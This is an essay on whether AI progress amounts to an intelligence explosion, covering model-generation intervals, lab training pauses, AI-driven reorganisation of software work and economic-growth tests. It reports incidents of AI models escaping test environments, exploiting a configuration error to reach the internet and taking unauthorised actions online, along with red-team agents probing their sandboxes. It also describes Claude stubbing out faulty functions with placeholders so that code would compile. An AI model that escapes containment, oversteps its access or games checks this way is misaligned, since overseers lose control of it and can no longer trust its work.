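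The growth rate can therefore stop rising even when AI has not run out of improvements. Someone who saw the acceleration end might conclude that the explosion had failed, when progress had actually settled at machine speed. The level of the growth rate and the time each turn of the loop now takes would both distinguish the two cases better than whether the growth rate is still rising.

### Are the turns getting shorter?

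Whether the gaps between OpenAI's major releases are steadily shrinking depends on which models are counted. The gap between numbered GPT generations fell from 29 months between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) to 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). If every later gap shrank by the same proportion, infinitely many generations would arrive by the summer of 2027. But including o1, a major advance that OpenAI released under a different kind of name in December 2024, makes the gaps 21, 8 and 13 months, which do not shrink steadily.

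Between 2024 and mid-2026, a model that took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept it for a median of about seven weeks. This short lead reflects competition more than the length of a turn. If four companies each take 28 weeks to build a better model, and their releases are evenly spaced, the lead changes every seven weeks. A fifth company would shorten the median without speeding up anyone's research. Identifying a trend would also require separate medians for the earlier and later parts of the period.

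Even a single company can release models much more often than it completes a turn of the loop. A factory can finish a car every minute although each one takes a day to build, because it works on many at once. A company can likewise train one model while it tests another and plans a third, and it can split one large improvement across several releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later, but those dates do not show that it used Opus 5.5 to develop the other two.

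Companies also hold back finished models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev blog post critical of Anthropic, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had held Mythos back from February to June. Delaying a public release lengthens the feedback loop only if the company's own researchers cannot use the model either, since otherwise the next turn begins before the release.

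One turn of the loop is most usefully measured from when a model starts to do research inside the company that built it to when a successor built with its help starts to do the same. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Until they do, it is unclear from the public record whether the turns have become shorter.

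### How people lengthened the loop in 2026

The length of a turn also depends on when people allow the next one to start. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment. OpenAI says the pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

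OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that both reinforcement learning and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the trained models, resumed on 1 October. The pause therefore interrupted two parts of the loop for 11 days, the reinforcement learning of frontier models and the help those models usually gave with research.

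Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules. OpenAI's two pauses have ended, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has restarted all the training it stopped.

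Anthropic has since chosen a longer delay without an incident to prompt it. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said the company had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The delay was still in force in early December.

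If a turn of the pre-training loop takes six months, a six-week delay lengthens it by almost a quarter, and an 11-day pause by 6 per cent. The real effect may be smaller, because researchers can use the time to prepare experiments or improve existing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 while it was holding back its next pre-training run.

Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the dates, since, as techtrenches.dev objects, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the run begin. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did change its schedule, because its share prospectus in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

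Anthropic's other new measure applies to every turn of the loop. The company promises to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Research on safety, alignment and security is exempt, and techtrenches.dev notes that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

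In Ord's mathematics, if the turns take a finite total time, a single pause of any fixed length only delays the singularity, because the total remains finite. A minimum wait on every turn makes the total infinite, which rules out a singularity as long as nobody gets around the wait.

Such a wait could still allow extremely fast growth. With 14 days between turns and no other delay, a company could complete 26 turns a year. If each turn doubled capability, capability would grow about 67-million-fold in that year. A 90-day wait would allow four turns, or sixteenfold growth, almost the same as in the example with a three-month minimum. Neither rule limits how much a company gains in one turn, and the company might respond by increasing that gain.

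The 14-day rule would have little effect at present, because each turn of the loop takes months. It would add 8 per cent to a six-month turn, but it would triple the length of a one-week turn. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 12 weeks.

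## How AI is changing the way work is organised

A shorter feedback loop gives companies better AI models sooner, but those models transform production only when people rearrange tasks, roles and supervision around them. Factories that bought electric motors took decades to reorganise work around them.

### Electric motors and the old factory

In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The walls had to be strong enough to hold up the shafts, and the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, even when that didn't match the order of the production steps.

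Public power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. Yet the economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories, and that their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners who bought motors left the factory otherwise unchanged and used them to turn sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive.

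David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay mainly to old plants that still worked and were not worth replacing. Electricity from regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. Someone also had to work out the details for each kind of factory. In a passage that Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, David describes how this work gradually produced architects and engineers who knew the new approach.

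In the 1920s, firms building new plants gave each machine its own motor. They could then put the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, use lighter buildings, and alter one department without stopping the rest. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) considers the energy savings less important than the extra output from the same capital and labour. American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and 13 of 14 major industrial groups shared in the improvement.

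Changes in the labour market contributed alongside motors. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which suited plants that a single careless worker could disrupt. We therefore can't use this history to predict how quickly AI will change work, especially since a firm can rearrange software without rebuilding its premises.

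Reorganising can also make a firm look less productive for a while and then exaggerate its gains, a pattern that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and the firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the process. Output falls to 90 units a day, and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent because the statistics don't count a better process as something the firm has produced. When the ten return, all 100 workers use the new process to make 120 units a day. Measured productivity then rises by a third, from 90 units to 120, although the new process is only 20 per cent better than the old one.

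People can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing productivity figure, because productivity would also stay flat if the technology were useless. It is a good explanation only where there is evidence of the investment, such as the year the ten workers spent on redesign.

### One engineer and 64 agents

A recent software project shows how far work can be reorganised around AI. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must decide when to free each piece of memory, and mistakes had caused a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects code with many such mistakes before it can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought translating them would take a small team a year, with no improvements for users in the meantime.

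In May 2026, Sumner tried using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun into Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the translated program passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner ran the process on all 1,448. One agent translated, two looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changed code but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. About 50 such workflows ran during the 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once.

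Sumner spent most of that time watching the workflows, and when something went wrong he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the full run, agents began overwriting one another's work, so he changed the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced some faulty functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and Claude stopped using the placeholders within a few hours.

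Tasks, roles and supervision had all changed. Agents did the translating and most of the reviewing, while the engineer designed the process, read samples of the code and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real errors.

Bun was unusually well suited to this. Its tests are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could be run unchanged on the Rust version, and on one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million checks. The old program defined what the new one should do. The 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported at one stage gave the agents a list of work to divide up. By contrast, a company designing a new product has no old version to copy and few tests of whether customers will want it.

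Even these tests missed some faults that the translation introduced. Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust removes from finished programs, so a feature worked during development and broke after release. About 4 per cent of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot guarantee that memory is handled correctly.

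The work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but he adds that they would never have done it. AI therefore made the rewrite worth doing, partly because it was so fast, rather than saving three years of wages. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that colleagues usually keep adding features to the old version during a rewrite, so a nine-month plan can take more than two years. This rewrite took 11 days, which left little time for the old version to change.

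Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. The translation evidently works in a widely used product. But nobody has published how many similar attempts have failed, and the account of the translation comes from an employee of the company that sells the model.

### A company that set out to double its output

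Changing the work of a whole company takes longer. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

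The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. They credit AI with an increase of about 1.5 times by April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and kept growing with further use.

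The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The simplest model gave an average gain of 42 per cent over the whole period after adoption. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14 and 18 per cent. Neither result was conclusive, but these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

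Checking the code sped up much less than writing it. The firm's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026, so the number that no person reviewed rose from roughly 11 to roughly 99. The share that people commented on also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent, and people approved most of the others they reviewed without comment.

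The firm had reorganised supervision, although its target covered only output. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the figure would not reflect code slowly becoming harder to understand.

The gains also varied with the age of the code. Using AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022. In older projects the estimated gain was 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. This resembles the trouble with old factories, but the newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause.

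Supervision is changing less evenly in open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined more than 2,000 AI-related projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people probably account for it. The review rate among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and later fell below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little responsibility for the code received less scrutiny than those from core members.

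### Where the gain is lost

Code in a merged pull request must still go through several steps before anyone uses it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains after each step, using records from more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

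| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Each step needs decisions as well as code. Somebody has to make the changes fit together, check them, and judge when the product is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. When the output of one stage grows by a factor A and the human work at the next stage grows by a factor H, the next stage's output in their model grows by:

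[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)H⁻³]^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when it receives 1 per cent more from the stage before. Suppose, for illustration, that θ is one half. If a team receives 2.8 times as many commits but has no more time to deal with them, its output rises to 1.24 times its original level. Even unlimited commits would raise it to only 1.26 times. If the team receives 2.8 times as many commits and also doubles the human work at that stage, its output rises to almost 2.3 times the original level. A firm can therefore gain far more by moving people from writing code to checking and combining it than by generating more code. An AI tool that could check code reliably would have a similar effect.

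The losses continue after release. Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and Chrome's but hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet the total use of new applications in their first three months, judged by ratings or downloads, has not risen in any of the four. Many of the additional applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses.

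The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised programmers' code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

### How far the change has spread

Programmers use AI far more than most workers do. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, more than 70 per cent of developers said they used AI every day, according to He and colleagues. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question each time. This share doesn't measure how deeply firms use AI, because a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot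 and a firm that has rebuilt its whole business around agents each count as one user.

Large companies have moved faster, but with little effect on profits so far. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This pattern would fit a J-curve, in which companies pay for redesign now and benefit later, but it would also fit if agents were saving time on tasks that never limited the business.

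Employment figures could reveal reorganisation that surveys miss, because a firm that gives its junior tasks to AI may stop hiring juniors. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. These findings fit a shift towards experienced staff supervising AI on tasks that beginners used to learn from.

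The gap could also have other causes. Software jobs are among the most exposed to AI, but software employers might have cut junior hiring even without AI, after hiring too many people. He and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the gains of junior and senior engineers, which gives that firm no obvious reason to prefer senior staff. Comparing junior hiring for the same job at firms that gave AI the junior tasks and firms that did not would be more informative than the national gap.

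The Bun project reorganised its work from start to finish, and the company that set out to double its output has changed how it checks code. In the rest of the economy, most of the evidence is of firms starting to use AI without reorganising, much as factory owners first used electric motors to turn their old shafts.

Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing firms that use AI equally heavily but differ in whether they have changed who does the work and who checks it. The equivalent in 1925 would have been to compare two factories with the same electrical horsepower, one of which still had its line shafts. If finished output per worker grows equally fast in both groups, then using AI is enough, and the gains should spread about as quickly as the tools do. If it grows much faster in the reorganised firms, most of the gain is still to come and will arrive only as fast as managers reorganise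 work. He and colleagues could not make this comparison, because everyone they studied worked under the same budgets, training and review rules.

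## Economic growth as a test

If AI makes firms more productive, the gain should eventually appear in national output. Some people therefore define the singularity, or the kind of AI that would cause it, by economic growth. Output weights each activity by what people pay for it, so a superhuman test score adds nothing unless somebody buys the AI's work. Outsiders can also track output without relying on AI companies' figures. But output may respond late, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

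### Hunting, farming and industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes two million years of economic history as a series of growth modes, each exponential at its own rate. His estimates of world output rest mainly on population for most of that time, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | When it became the largest |
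|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 |

In the version of the model Hanson preferred, industry takes over from farming so gradually that growth was still climbing towards its full industrial rate when he wrote. At that full rate, output would double every 6.3 years, which is faster than the world economy has ever doubled. In a simpler version that adds four exponentials together, industry doubles output every 15 years and has dominated since 1903.

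If the next growth mode after industry sped up growth by as large a factor as earlier modes did, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, it would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. If each mode multiplies total output by a similar factor, the change comes in 1976, 1996 or 2072 in Hanson's preferred version, and the first two dates had already passed when he published these estimates. If instead each mode itself grows by a similar factor while it dominates, the dates are 2067, 2075 and 2120. These estimates all rest on very few past transitions, one of which was from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations.

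Hanson also fitted a singular curve to the same data. It reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent, against less than 2 per cent for the exponential modes. The modes have more adjustable constants, so they should fit better, but the result shows that long-run acceleration could consist of a few jumps between steady growth rates instead of following a singular curve.

### How much growth would be enough

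The research funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky, 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). It later complained that most people misunderstood this definition, perhaps because they had heard so much talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

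Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined explosive growth as growth above 30 per cent a year. Both thresholds imply much smaller accelerations than those in Hanson's history, in which farming made growth about 250 times faster and industry made it at least 60 times faster again.

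*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) considers how suddenly growth would rise. According to AI Impacts, Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

| Output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 35 years | 2% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
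| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output has never doubled in eight years, let alone four. Christiano's test depends on which of two events happens first, and neither has happened, so it can't show whether a takeoff has started.

### The long record

Explosive growth seems less absurd when judged against the long history of world output rather than the past century alone. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists how long world output took to double. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took a thousand years, and later ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years.

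In 1993, Michael Kremer explained the speed-up by the feedback loop between population and technology. The loop can be strong because everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. In his model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives almost the same singular curve that von Foerster fitted. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with larger populations had faster technical progress. This comparison is better evidence than a fitted curve because it tests the mechanism.

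Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) applies the idea to output. Suppose an economy's output is its technology multiplied by its other inputs, both start at 1, and investment in each generation raises both by the amount of current output. In the first generation, both rise to 2 and output rises to 4. In the next, both rise by 4 to reach 6, and output rises to 36. Output grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. If technology improved only at a fixed rate, as in Robert Solow's standard growth model, growth could not keep accelerating like this.

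David Roodman fitted a version of such a process that includes chance events to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. On that path, output would reach $500 trillion in 2037, after growing by an average of about 11 per cent a year from 2019. The range accounts for chance events and uncertainty in the fit, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

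Roodman tested his model by refitting it to the data before each date and checking where the next figure fell among its predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of those predictions, and all four figures since 1990 were towards the low end. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by 3.7 per cent a year. This also counts against Hanson's preferred version, in which growth should have been rising towards 11.6 per cent.

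The main objection to these projections is that growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. The shortest doubling listed in *Hyperbolic growth* took 15 years and ended in 1975, and the next took 20 years. According to Davidson, output per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years.

He argues that growth accelerated while higher output led to a larger population, and stopped accelerating when richer families stopped having more children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising. AI could restore the link between output and population, because a richer economy can build more AI systems to do research even if families stay small.

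That is a reason to think acceleration could resume, but it gives no date. One commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* thought the recent stagnation should delay Roodman's projection by at least 20 to 40 years, which would put the median between 2067 and 2087. Even that range may be too precise for the data. A modeller commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* said the data were so bad that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate.

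### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for warning signs in modern American data. He set the threshold for a singularity at economic growth above 20 per cent a year. In his theory, whether one occurs depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace everything else in production.

Suppose the number of workers is constant and all capital gets 10 per cent better each year. If α is capital's share of income and the capital stock grows as fast as output, the growth rate is:

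10% × α / (1 − α)

When capital's share is 40 per cent, growth is 6.7 per cent. At a share of 80 per cent, growth is 40 per cent, and it rises without limit as the share approaches 100 per cent. The share rises by itself if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. In Nordhaus's simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years, although the pace of invention stays constant. Growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share passes 80 per cent, later than the formula implies, because the capital stock lags behind output.

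He first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. Such a shift would also raise growth, though not without limit. Across 89 categories from 1929 to 2012, consumers had shifted slightly away from those goods. He then ran six tests on production.

| What a singularity requires | What Nordhaus found | Result | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
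| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | None |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Failed | None |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Passed | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Failed | None |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, mainly through intellectual property | Passed | More than 100 years away |
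| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Failed | None |

In the second test, productivity means total factor productivity, the output that extra labour and capital do not explain. The sixth test addresses the complaint that statisticians miss improvements in digital technology. If computers were better than the statistics recorded, the industries that use them would seem to produce more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no general sign of this.

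The two dates are the weakest part of the exercise. Capital's share was about 40 per cent, so at 0.47 points a year it would take roughly 85 years to reach 80 per cent. At two points a year it would take 20. Nordhaus could not know which rate would apply once AI could do office work, so his tests are better at showing that a singularity had not begun by 2015 than at showing when one might.

### What later data change

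The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's tests every month. It keeps three of them: productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It drops two because they are hard to measure. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, because AI might eventually let each unit of capital produce far more, which would lower the ratio. The failure of that test in Nordhaus's work therefore counts for less than it seemed to.

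On 1 July 2026, the lab rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. It saw "no decisive evidence". US output growth was around its historical average, and neither labour productivity nor total factor productivity showed a break from recent levels. The indicators that had moved mostly measured what firms own and who gets the income. Information-processing equipment's share of capital, which was falling when Nordhaus examined it, had returned to levels last seen in the early 2000s.

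An indicator can be rated "strong" without having accelerated. The lab rates an indicator as mild evidence if it is above the 80th percentile of the range expected from its 2010 level, and as strong evidence if it is above the 95th. If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would reach mild or strong by chance. Six did, but a share that continues an old upward trend will also pass these thresholds in time. The lab describes both of its strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical trends, so neither shows an acceleration.

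### Spending on AI and output from AI

The money going into AI has grown far faster than the economy. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much but not all of this is for data centres. In September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, up from about $6 billion at the end of 2024. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

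Building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody uses it, because the national accounts count construction and equipment as investment. If a company spends $100 billion on American data centres and $60 billion goes on imported chips, American GDP rises by $40 billion. The planned increase of $315 billion is about 1 per cent of a US economy of more than $30 trillion, so it must add less than that to growth once imports and foreign sites are excluded. Spending also adds to growth only if it is higher than the year before, so if the four companies spent $725 billion again in 2027, they would add nothing to that year's growth.

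Revenue comes closer to measuring AI's output, but it can still rise when total output doesn't. If a law firm pays $100,000 for an AI service and sells the same advice at the same price, it transfers income to the AI company without changing total output. Output rises only if the firm sells more or better work, or frees people who then produce something elsewhere.

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. The survey came too early to cover most of 2026's models, and executives may not notice small gains, though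 they would probably notice large ones.

### Why the figures might stay flat

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that an intelligence explosion has been under way for decades and appears as steady economic growth. Computers and smartphones spread too gradually to produce a visible jump in GDP, and he expects the same of AI.

The history of computing supports part of this. Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014, yet American productivity growth slowed after the 1950s. Evidently, one input can improve very quickly without making output grow faster. Growth might have slowed further without computers, but nobody can observe that. The argument fails over longer periods, because the Industrial Revolution did change the growth rate. It also applies the word "explosion" to growth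 that isn't accelerating, so any year of ordinary growth would confirm it.

Another explanation is that GDP misses free services. Someone who gets good medical advice from a free chatbot is better off, but the benefit barely shows up in GDP. This can explain a small gap between true and official growth more easily than a large one. For true growth to be 20 per cent when the official figure is 2 per cent, Americans would have to gain more than $5 trillion of uncounted benefits in one year, or about $16,000 each. Half a percentage point of hidden growth would require only about $450 each, which is quite believable. Free services that businesses use are less of a problem, since their benefits should appear in what those businesses sell.

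Charles Jones, whose equation for ideas underlies the estimates of the feedback loop, argued in 2026 that the effects will be slow because production depends on its weak links. If a product requires many tasks, the ones that AI cannot do hold back the rest. Suppose AI makes a share s of all tasks A times more productive, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Output is then multiplied by:

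1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

If AI makes 30 per cent of tasks ten times more productive, output rises by 37 per cent. If it makes them infinitely productive, output rises by 43 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold gain. Automating 90 per cent of tasks completely would raise output tenfold, and automating the last tenth as well would remove the limit on output.

This is the best explanation of the four, because it makes predictions that could fail. Output should follow the share of tasks that AI can do and hardly respond to further improvement on tasks it already does well. People should also spend a falling share of their money on the tasks that become cheap. Nordhaus's consumption data fit that second prediction overall, but spending on six digital categories rose as their prices fell. The argument doesn't show that growth must stay slow, because the weak links would disappear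 quickly if AI quickly took over the remaining tasks.

Others reply that output is a late indicator. The gap between narrow and broad capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe is one reason to expect a delay. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how late the signal could be even without that gap. Suppose AI can replace people in all work, human output stays at 1, and AI output starts at 0.004 and triples every year.

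| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output falls just short of doubling in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and any growth in human output would make up the difference. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, yet in year 1 nobody could have distinguished AI's contribution from the growth of an ordinary good year.

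Real interest rates might rise before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates. The Stanford lab rated interest rates as neutral in an earlier edition of its tracker and as mild evidence by July 2026, but heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, if the reports are right, is about 0.4 per cent of US output, which happens to match the starting point in the table. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If it kept tripling, it would exceed 10 per cent of today's output within three years. This is not a forecast, because revenue is not output and the table ignores weak links. But if economic growth were still ordinary at that point, it would be hard to explain by saying that growth is a late indicator. It would be strong evidence that AI was not replacing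 people as easily as the table assumes.

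## Whether reaching AGI matters more than the rate of change

Economic statistics may take years to show whether AI has changed the rate of growth, so people may look for a single event instead. The usual candidate is AGI, which Jensen Huang thinks has already arrived. AGI would work as a marker only if people agreed on how to recognise it and reaching it changed what happened next.

### How one system can pass and fail

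In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* also describes the later "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make coffee. A program without a body fails both tests, however well it reasons.

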